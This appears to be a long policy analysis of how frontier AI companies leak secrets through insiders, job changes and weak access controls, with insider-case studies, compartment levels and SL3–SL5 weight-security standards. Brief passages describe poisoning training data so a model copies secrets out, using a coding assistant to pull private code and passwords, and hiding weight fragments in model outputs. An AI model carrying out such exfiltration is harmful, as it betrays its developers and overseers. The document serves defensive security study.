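The leading AI companies employ thousands of people each, rather than Hadshar's hundred. If 9,000 people across three companies all knew one secret, the yearly chance of a leak would be 59% if each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it per year, and 0.45% if each had a 1 in 2 million chance. No available evidence settles which rate is closer to the truth, though the lower one is hard to believe for secrets that can slip out in conversation. Whatever the rate, as long as the total risk is fairly small, telling a third as many people cuts it by about two-thirds.

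A merged project could vet many people but give only some of them access to secrets, as a government can. According to official figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, the number of people eligible for a clearance rose from about 4.6 million in the 2021 financial year to about 5.5 million early in 2026. The number with access stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 million, fewer than half of those eligible.

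A list of authorised people still undercounts n, as the offenders without clearances show. Herbig found 62 of them across the whole period from 1947. Twenty-one had an accomplice with access, ten relied on their memory of secrets from an earlier job, and five stole classified material. Sixteen passed on unclassified information, which can still be a crime under American law. Spouses, friends and former colleagues belong in the count if they can reach the secret. The number of former employees in particular grows over time. A project of 150 people that replaces a tenth of them each year has 225 people who know after five years.

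### Why people leak

So far q has stood for every kind of leak, but a merger would affect deliberate leaks, such as selling secrets to a foreign state, differently from careless ones, such as talking too much at dinner.

Money was the sole or main motive for 63% of the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying in the 1980s, but for only 37% of those who began later. Loyalty to another country or cause was almost as common in the later group, at 35%. Most of that group (68%) received no payment, so for many of them higher salaries would not have removed the attraction of spying. Background checks at hiring also have limits, because over half of the later group were 40 or older when they began and may have passed such a check years before. Looking for contact with foreign intelligence officers is not enough either, since about 60% volunteered and friends or relatives recruited a good share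 of the others. These motives and routes into spying have little to do with rivalry between American companies.

The presence of rival companies strongly affects theft for a new employer, because the thief needs a company that can use the secret and will reward whoever brings it. A competitor is the natural candidate. Vetting designed to find debts or foreign loyalties may show nothing wrong with an ambitious engineer who wants a better job across town. A company can raise salaries to keep the people who know most, but its rivals can offer them more. Merging the companies would remove the American buyers, but not a foreign company or a foreign state that wanted to build its own models.

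People who leak secrets through loose talk don't plan to, and often don't feel they have done wrong. In 2024 Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, claimed that a foreign power could learn the companies' secrets without an elaborate operation, by going to San Francisco parties or looking through office windows. He offered this as a warning rather than a measurement, and the companies may well have become more careful since. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because researchers at different companies share friends and enjoy discussing hard problems with people who understand them. Vetting and pay do little to prevent this. With a single project, fewer outsiders could follow a technical hint, but the project's own staff would probably speak more freely among themselves, and each colleague who overheard a secret would add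 one to n.

Other people leak out of conscience, as in the cases Grimes studied. Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about the FBI's forensic methods between 1992 and 1997, and went public only after they had ignored him. Higher pay would probably not have kept him quiet, but an organisation that acted on complaints might have. Vetting for loyalty may even favour people who are deeply troubled by their own government's wrongdoing. If several companies compete, an employee who dislikes how one handles a danger can move to another that handles it better, whereas in a single project they can only stay, leave the field or go to the press. People who leak out of conscience usually want to expose conduct rather than methods, but the documents that prove the conduct may also describe the methods.

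### Changing jobs before and after a merger

Employees who move between companies carry knowledge with them even if they take no files. The AI industry was partly built this way. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Suppose that each year a tenth of the 300 people in Hadshar's three companies move to one of the other two, and that one in twenty of those who move takes a particular secret along. The chance that the secret reaches a competitor within a year would be 78.5%. Both fractions are guesses, but even if they were much lower, job changes would still be a far more frequent source of leaks than spying.

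Leaks between American companies through job changes are less harmful than leaks abroad, at least to a government whose main worry is a foreign state, because the technique stays in American hands. The harm comes later and indirectly, as each company that learns the technique adds its own staff to the people who know it. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it each year, spreading it from one company of 100 employees to all three raises the yearly risk from 1% to 3%. Merging the companies ends the movement between them, but if the merged project shares the technique with all 300 employees, the technique spreads to everyone at once instead of over a few years through job changes. The merger prevents this sort of leak only where it also keeps the original teams' knowledge apart, which separate companies already do to some extent.

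Merging the projects would itself cause some people to leave. Closing the rival projects would put their staff out of work, and even a true merger would leave some managers with duplicate jobs, cancel some research and include people who did not want to work for the government. Herbig defines disgruntlement as resentment or disappointment, usually over treatment at work. It was the sole or main motive for 10 of the 67 recent offenders and played some part for 20.

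Some of the people in her study resemble the losers in a merger. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, resented the terms of his retirement in 1989 and took home classified documents on stealth and anti-submarine programmes. He later offered them for $100,000 to a buyer who was part of an FBI operation. Brian Orr worked on the computer network that controls American military satellites. When the Air Force withdrew his access in 2011, he retired with technical data that could have helped someone disrupt the network, and sold it for $5,000 to an undercover agent he believed represented China. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy technician, wrote down from memory what he knew about tracking submarines and left it in a hollow tree for people he believed were Russian handlers.

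These cases show that resentful or departing employees sometimes try to sell what they know, but we can't tell how often, because nobody has counted the far larger number who left angry and did nothing. To illustrate the scale with guessed numbers, suppose the merged project has 1,000 staff, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, and that the merger also pushes out 100 people who know the secret and are ten times as likely to leak. The 100 leavers then add as much risk as the 1,000 staff, and the yearly chance of a leak rises from 9.5% to 18.1%.

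This extra risk would be greatest in the first months, because people who have left learn nothing new and what they know goes out of date. The project could pay them well to wait before taking another job, or find them less sensitive work. It would have less room to do so if the government required everyone to hold a clearance, because it would then have to turn away people who already knew the secrets. If a national project excluded foreign-born researchers, those already working at the companies would take their knowledge with them. They would have good reason to resent the country that had dismissed them, and some would have job offers from the country they came from. A security official might still favor excluding them, because 890 of the spies the Cato Institute identified were born abroad and 583 in the United States.

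## Insider cases at AI companies

Leak rates among government employees may be a poor guide to leak rates at AI companies, but few insider cases at these companies have reached a criminal court. The two best documented cases involve engineers. Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages of internal documents at Google, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of hiding a recorder in a conference room at OpenAI. He has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial.

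### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 as a mid-level software engineer. He worked on the systems that link thousands of chips to train one large model, which gave him access to internal documents about Google's own AI chips and the ones it buys from Nvidia. According to The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business that followed his trial, he routinely copied text and screenshots from the company's intranet into his notes. On 21 May 2022 he uploaded 129 files of these notes to a personal account, and he kept uploading until May 2023.

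Counts of the files Linwei Ding took vary. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 confidential files, while a 2025 indictment put the number above 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The uploads came to more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors said 2,425 of these contained trade secrets. The pages described how Google builds and runs the supercomputers that train its models, but they were not model weights. A cap on how fast data can leave a server might stop someone from copying weights, but it would hardly have slowed Ding.

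Within weeks of the first upload, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer for about $14,000 a month, and he accepted. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told Chinese investors that he could replicate and improve on Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google's security staff first became suspicious in December 2023, when they saw that Ding had uploaded 66 files, some with information about colleagues. They suspected he meant to change jobs and take people with him. An investigator interviewed him by video on 8 December, when Ding was in China raising money and it was one in the morning there. He said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty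 of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

Two days after he resigned, someone outside Google told the company that he had presented Zhisuan at an investors' event in Beijing. Google suspended his access within an hour, and its investigators then found the uploads in the logs of his work laptop. FBI agents searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing and more than nineteen months after the first upload.

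Google's staff explained at the trial why they had missed Ding's copying. The software that tracks uploads and downloads records six million events a day, and the way Ding copied the documents removed the labels it relied on. Ding had also given his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office while Ding was abroad. His laptop's network address placed him in China, but the company did not notice the conflict with the badge swipes.

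The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, and Ding's proven connections were to Chinese companies (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison, above the guideline range of zero to six months but far below the nearly six years that prosecutors wanted (Atkins, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, 2026). The government is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts (KSAT, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

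It is unclear how much harm he did. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the documents to anyone, and an expert for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. Before Rongshu hired him, a recruiter had relayed one Chinese company's worry that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because its technology was so distinctive. Know-how from one company may therefore be less useful to another than a list of stolen files suggests.

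Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If that is accurate, the nineteen months Google took to discover it are even more worrying, because a trained, state-backed spy would presumably have been harder to catch.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint against him, which alleges that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He was not authorised to join meetings there. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

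If the allegations are true, the OpenAI employee's job still helped him by giving him access to the building and to an internal AI tool. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, he asked the tool about meeting rooms, calendars and the places where executives met outside partners.

OpenAI's staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026, about two days after it was installed. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, says they found it during a routine check. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates. On 5 October he went into the room and looked behind the television, and the same day security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left unattended. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October.

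The recording may have gone on for longer than two days. In November prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings from throughout September of OpenAI meetings and conversations on Alfozan's computer. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, many of the recordings included possible trade secrets and he appeared to have uploaded some to an online storage service. Prosecutors also said they had found a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

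After the arrest, OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The later allegations don't contradict this, since a microphone records conversations, not data on servers.

The charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with spying or stealing trade secrets. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that prosecutors did point to his Saudi contacts, including a member of the royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI initiative. His lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

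In November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, although one prosecutor told the court soon afterwards that his computer contained trade-secret material. On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him released on a $1 million bond. Tse noted that the case, as it stood, was not about espionage, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

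### How much an ordinary employee could see

The discovery of the recorder did not surprise several former OpenAI employees. In November 2026 The Indian Express carried a Reuters investigation based partly on five people familiar with the company's security practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, which its staff used to share code and messages. The repository's complexity may once have deterred some thieves, but an AI agent can now search it.

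Some employees had raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Staff took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository contains neither all of its code nor the critical details of its models, including their weights. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one of the sources, an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving security in August.

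Both accounts describe a large shared store of code, and they differ mainly over how much of the important material is in it. The five people are anonymous, and some of what they describe is in the past. But the shared repository still existed in July 2026, when three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached it from there. They reported what they had found, and OpenAI thanked them. Outsiders who take over an ordinary employee's account can therefore reach whatever that employee can read.

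Google may have had a similar problem. Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents he took were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). That argument clearly served his defense, and the jury convicted him anyway. Google did restrict some documents, since Ding was denied access to several that he tried to open on its intranet after resigning.

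If competition explains weak security, as DePue believes, that is an argument for merging the companies. But a single project that the government set up to beat China would also be in a hurry, and its managers might sacrifice security for speed too.

### Lawsuits between companies

Companies also accuse each other of taking secrets through the people they hire. Elon Musk's company xAI sued one of its former employees in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reports that a judge dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026, let xAI try again, and dismissed it for good in June. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to misappropriate trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). An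 employee can take secrets without any encouragement from the next employer, so the ruling leaves open whether any secrets left xAI.

A larger dispute, between Apple and OpenAI, is about consumer devices rather than AI models. Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that OpenAI had used job candidates and new employees to obtain Apple's secrets, and had asked candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews. Larson reports in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* that OpenAI denies wrongdoing but agreed in October not to use the secrets in question.

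In November OpenAI made the reverse accusation, saying that a former Apple employee had worked at OpenAI for six months, gained access to its plans for future devices, and then gone back to Apple. OpenAI alleges that he sent dozens of documents about prototypes to his own phone numbers and presented its projects to Apple executives in July (WAM, *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers*, 2026). He left OpenAI in June, but the company first raised the matter in court on 14 October, when it asked for time to investigate (Berg, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*, 2026). Apple calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case.

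The dispute gives a rough figure for how often people who change jobs take information with them. OpenAI says 400 people have joined it from Apple. Apple's suit names two former employees, and Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple suspects at least 11 more of keeping or using its information. If Apple were right about all 13, that would be about 3% of those who moved. This is not far from the one in twenty guessed above for a single secret, though Apple's accusations cover secrets of any kind. No court has ruled on the accusations, and Apple can only accuse the people it has noticed.

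### Inferring anything from so few cases

Insiders have taken documents and know-how from AI companies. At Google, it took nineteen months for anyone to notice that an engineer named Ding had taken files. This delay should not be treated as typical, because Ding drew attention to himself by advertising his Google experience on a stage in Beijing. An engineer who took the same files and kept quiet might never have been discovered. Court cases overrepresent careless thieves because they leave out those who escape notice.

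Better records from the companies would only partly solve this. If nobody had tipped off Google, its files would have shown a minor case, closed on 8 December 2023, of an employee who uploaded 66 files and promised to delete them. Calculating a leak rate per person, which is roughly possible for Americans with security clearances, would also require knowing how many employees had access to comparable secrets and for how long.

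We also have no merged AI project to compare with these companies, so we can only speculate about what a merger would have changed. It would have ended the rivalry between xAI and OpenAI, but probably not the one between OpenAI and Apple, since Apple would be unlikely to join a frontier AI project. The Chinese start-up that hired Ding and the investors he courted would still have existed.

A government project that admitted only American citizens would have kept out both Ding and Alfozan, who were permanent residents. But Alfozan's lawyers say he was about to become a citizen. The government could also impose the same rule on separate companies.

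## How compartments limit what one person can leak

Google and OpenAI both let ordinary employees read a good deal more than their jobs required. The usual remedy is to divide secrets into compartments, each open only to named people who need its contents. An engineer like Ding could still steal, but only from his own compartment.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle of their framework for protecting algorithmic insights, which they developed with 20 experts. The framework lists 44 routes of attack, 38 of them taken from RAND's earlier study of model weights. Five of the six new ones work because people can see, overhear or remember an insight. A spy can read a screen over someone's shoulder, watch through a window, hide a recorder in a meeting room, draw a researcher into a friendly technical conversation, or approach a former employee. The sixth is to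 tamper with a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

The experts worried most about human intelligence. They thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and talkative former employees, because exploiting them depends more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Compartments help because researchers can't reveal methods they never learned.

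### Dr. Chen asks for a training recipe

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an invented company to show how compartments work. The company's training team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who is on a separate team that selects training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

If the company takes no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read, and Dr. Chen saves it on her laptop. An attacker who takes over the laptop or any of those employees' accounts gets a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs, and nobody can tell afterwards how many copies exist.

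According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a hacker took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI in 2023, and OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. In October 2026 a security start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records.

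Level 1 of the framework adds ordinary security measures, such as encryption and secure sign-in, but no compartments. Dr. Chen can open the training team's files, and so can anyone who steals any employee's login.

At level 2, the company shares sensitive research only with teams that need it, but by habit rather than through a formal system. Dr. Chen's manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An attacker who gets into her account can see the summary and her own team's work, but not the recipe. This protection depends on the good judgement of the head of the training team, since nothing prevents them from sending the whole recipe.

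Level 3 makes the compartments formal. Each has a codeword, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement. A member of the recipe's compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel. Even an attacker who takes over all of the data team's systems, rather than one account, gets only the summary. The monitoring software also flags unusual requests, such as those from a spy who asks one compartment after another for material.

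At level 4, each compartment has separate encryption keys, so even an attacker who controls every server the data team uses can't decrypt the recipe. Two members of the recipe's compartment must approve Dr. Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies her as the recipient. If the summary turns up at a competitor, the company can trace it to a particular transfer.

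At Level 5, the two teams work in separate, shielded buildings, and nobody may belong to both. Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content, and the answer comes back on a storage device controlled by two people. No network connects the teams, so a thief has to break into each compartment separately or recruit someone from it.

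In every version of the story, the attacker starts on Dr. Chen's side. An attacker who recruits a member of the training team could get the recipe even at level 5, although there would be fewer people to recruit and they would be harder to reach. A summary detailed enough to help Dr. Chen may also give away most of an insight that takes only a few sentences to explain.

### When a thief needs every part

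Compartments can also divide a single secret. Suppose a training method has four parts and is useless without all of them, and each part independently has a 10% chance of leaking in a given year. The chance that at least one part leaks that year is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), but the chance that all four leak is only 0.01% (0.1⁴).

Now suppose that three companies each hold the same four parts, and that a thief can combine one company's first part with another's second. A part stays secret only if none of the three companies leaks it, so its chance of leaking is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The chance that all four parts leak is 0.271⁴, or about 0.54%. The table compares this with companies that don't divide the secret, where a single leak gives away the whole method.

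| Who holds the method | Chance of losing all of it, undivided | Chance of losing all of it, in four compartments |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 10% | 0.01% |
| Three companies | 27.1% | 0.54% |

In this example, compartments matter more than the number of projects. Merging the three companies without compartments cuts the risk from 27.1% to 10%. Dividing the secret inside each company without a merger cuts it to 0.54%, and doing both cuts it further.

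Most of the difference between 0.54% and 0.01% comes from the assumption that parts are interchangeable between companies. If a part works only with the other three from the same company, the risk for three companies is 0.03%. The Chinese company that doubted whether Google's engineers would adapt well elsewhere was worried about this sort of mismatch.

A patient thief can also collect parts over several years. After five years at the same rates, each part has a 41% chance of having leaked from a single project, and the chance that all four have leaked is 2.8%. With three companies and interchangeable parts, the chance that all four have leaked is about 40%. These figures assume that the parts are still useful after five years, but many insights lose their value much sooner. Dividing a secret therefore works best if the secret goes out of date before a thief can collect all the parts.

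Separate companies can act as compartments, but only where their secrets differ. If one company has the best data, another the best architecture and a third the best way of refining a model, a thief who wants all three has to steal from all three companies. If each theft independently has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that all three succeed is 0.1%.

### Why real compartments protect less

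Part of a secret can still be useful to a thief. If each of the four parts is worth a quarter of the whole, dividing the secret makes losses smaller but more frequent, and does not by itself reduce the average loss. An undivided secret has a 10% chance of leaking completely, so the average loss is 10% of its value. A divided secret loses an average of 0.4 of its four parts, which is also 10% of its value.

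The average loss falls only if each part becomes less likely to leak, which should happen if fewer people know it. If only a quarter of the staff know each part, and everyone is equally likely to leak, the chance for each part drops from 10% to about 2.6%, and so does the average loss.

Compartments may not stop an attacker who needs only one part of a system. *AI Integrity* (2026) suggests having different teams build the filters that clean a model's training data, so that no insider understands the whole process. But an attacker who wanted to get data past one of those filters might need help only from the team that built it.

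Some people must also know all the parts, because someone has to combine the architecture, the data and the training method into a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that level 5 is particularly hard for AI research because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. Suppose ten people know all four parts, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a year. The chance that one of them does is 0.1%, ten times the chance that the four parts leak separately. If three companies each have ten such people, their total risk is about 0.84%, compared with 0.11% for one project. This makes the three companies about eight times as likely as the single project to lose the method, rather than 54 times.

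Access lists also need upkeep. A safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to an executive's email, and that it never did, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

AI tools inside a company can undermine compartments too. An assistant that can read all of the company's code may reveal one team's method in a suggestion to a programmer on another team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a 2025 attack in which researchers used GitHub's coding assistant to extract source code and passwords from private repositories. At level 4, they would bar developers who work with sensitive insights from using coding assistants that run on an outside company's servers. An internal assistant with access to every compartment could still reveal secrets.

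Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, warn that AI systems doing research inside the companies already have an insider's access to the most sensitive code, data and models. In the arithmetic above, such a system counts as another employee who knows all four parts, and many people can query it.

Compartments are harder to maintain now that AI assistants, and not only people, can read across them. A company could give each compartment its own assistant, but then no assistant could use what the other teams know. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that organisations face a "Catch-22", because an AI assistant needs more information to do its job than it should have.

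### What compartments cost research

OpenAI has tried something like levels 2 and 3. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes a system called "information tenting", which OpenAI tightened in 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. Only people formally admitted to a project could discuss it, and OpenAI moved its most sensitive projects to computers without an internet connection. The system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. It evidently did not cover everything, since most of OpenAI's code was still in one shared repository in July 2026.

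City AM doesn't give a figure for the delay, and good figures are hard to find even for government projects, though governments have used compartments for much longer. One of the open research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is how much the rules for secure facilities slow down government projects.

The higher levels would also change how researchers live. At level 4, they would have to report personal relationships that might expose them to pressure, seek approval for foreign travel, and be searched when leaving secure areas. Their employer would review what they published, including on social media. At level 5, they could not work remotely on protected insights and might have to live on or beside the site. The company would have to follow the rules even when its systems failed.

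The experts disagreed over whether this was worthwhile. Both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that the costs were high, but they differed over whether the benefits justified the costs in particular organisations. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity also doubted the value of soundproofed and shielded rooms, while most of those with an intelligence background thought them essential for defending against a state.

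The panel's views on what spies can do deserve more weight than its views on how much compartments would hinder research. Four of the 20 experts specialised in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety.

If strict compartments slowed a project's research by a quarter, it would lose three months a year to a foreign rival working at full speed. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the gap between American and Chinese models at generally six to 12 months. At that rate, the compartments would use up the lead in roughly two to four years, even if nobody stole anything.

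But a theft could erase much of the lead at once. If the lead is nine months and a theft would erase all of it, compartments that delay research by three months a year are worth having only if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 33 percentage points. An informal need-to-know rule that slowed research by 2%, or about a week a year, would have to cut that chance by only about three points. These figures are guesses, but they suggest level 2 is much easier to justify than level 5.

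Secrecy can also make it harder to notice that a model is dangerous. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 after suspecting them of leaking its model designs to an outside researcher. The company told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information. One of them said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. If that is true, the company has also made it more likely that employees will leak for reasons of conscience.

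### Whether a merged project would keep its compartments

Separate companies already have some of level 5's protections against each other. They have their own buildings, networks and staff, and people rarely work for two of them at once. They maintain this separation because they compete, so no government has to enforce it. The separation is far from perfect, since employees change jobs and the companies share suppliers such as Mercor.

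The companies are trying to apply the same separation to outsiders who test their models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed preventing this by barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees, but excluded its models' architectures because it thought them especially likely to leak.

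A merger would remove the commercial reason for keeping these secrets apart. Suppose again that three companies each have one method unknown to the others, with a 10% chance of leaking each year. The chance that a thief gets all three is 0.1%. If a merged project tells everyone about all three, a single leak can expose them together. Even if the chance of a leak stays at 10%, the chance of losing all three methods is a hundred times higher. The project could keep the three original teams apart, but it would then lose much of the potential benefit of merging, because no team could build on another's methods.

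The project could instead divide its work by subject, with separate compartments for areas such as data and architecture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest boundaries like these, though they leave the choice to each organisation. Each compartment would combine what all three companies knew about its subject. A thief who needed a complete recipe would have to steal from every compartment, and could not get a missing part from a second or third company. But one compartment would be enough to give a thief all three companies' methods for selecting data.

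The government has long used compartments, most famously in the Manhattan Project. Companies lack the vetting that, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), they need to compartment sensitive work, and the government could provide it. But managers in a hurry to beat China might let researchers talk freely across compartments.

Companies can also build compartments without merging. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. If other companies did the same, a merger would add less security than it would today.

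A merged project would also start with many people who already knew much of their old company's recipe. Strict compartments from the first day could stop them from learning the other companies' methods, but each person could still leak what they already knew. The compartments would fully protect only what the project's researchers discovered after the merger.

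## What it takes to protect one project or several against a leading state

Compartments are of little use if a foreign intelligence service can take over the computers that enforce them. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could not yet keep such a service out. Two people familiar with the matter told the paper that assessors had placed both companies at or slightly below SL3. That security level is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, not a leading state. Reuters could not verify the report.

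### How far the companies have got

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Free Press Journal (2026) also quotes Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, as saying that the companies could do a lot more and should be required to.

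Anthropic's own risk report from August 2026, summarised in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), fits this rating. Anthropic aims its protections at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that string together previously unknown flaws, and it believes no other frontier developer can stop them either.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition covers ordinary engineers whose job involves the weights, whatever their skill. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a company that can't promise to stop these people has probably not quite reached it.

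Anthropic lists ten main protections for its weights. For example, a second employee must approve access, privileged users must sign in again every hour, and the network limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. In the August report, Anthropic withheld its caveats about six of the ten. It expects protecting the weights to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computers from suppliers whose security varies. A merged project that rented the same computers would have the same problem.

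Progress has been slow. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, the speaker in *Security*, estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, though a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much less secure. If her estimate and the new ratings are both right, OpenAI and Anthropic have gained at most about one level in a year and a half. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, Anthropic has since put more effort into security by delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, moving dozens of employees to security work and restricting the use of its development computers.

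Ratings for OpenAI and Anthropic alone don't identify the weakest link, because Google, Meta and xAI also build frontier models. A thief who would accept any of them would look for the least secure of the five companies. Merging only OpenAI and Anthropic would leave the other three as targets, and the merged project would itself be at about SL3.

### From SL3 to SL5

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) is a detailed plan for the first step. It contains 262 security measures, adapted from a catalogue kept by the US government's standards institute, that address 31 routes of attack RAND considers highly feasible. A company should be able to put the measures in place within six to 12 months. Five companies could follow the plan at the same time, so merging them would not achieve SL3 any sooner.

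SL4 is harder, partly because a company has to let so much data out. If 500 million people each receive 1,000 tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, the model sends out two terabytes of text daily, which may be as much data as its own weights. A limit on total traffic can't stop a thief from hiding pieces of the weights in these answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes verifying the model's output so that hidden data stands out. This is meant to help developers move from SL3 to SL4 by making a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

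Anthropic no longer requires itself to reach SL4 alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now recommends SL4 for the whole industry, because it thinks a company that took on such burdens by itself would fall behind. Anthropic did not lower its existing protections when it made this change.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is a first draft of a standard for SL5. Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical members include about 100 security engineers from frontier companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft covers 43 measures that take years to prepare and leaves the many quicker ones for later versions. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to.

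Under the draft, a project does its research on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay on that network in "enclaves", each a group of machines in a single building that runs only tested and signed code. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeats every other defence still can't copy the weights out quickly enough to be useful. Anything too large for the limit has to leave on an encrypted disk.

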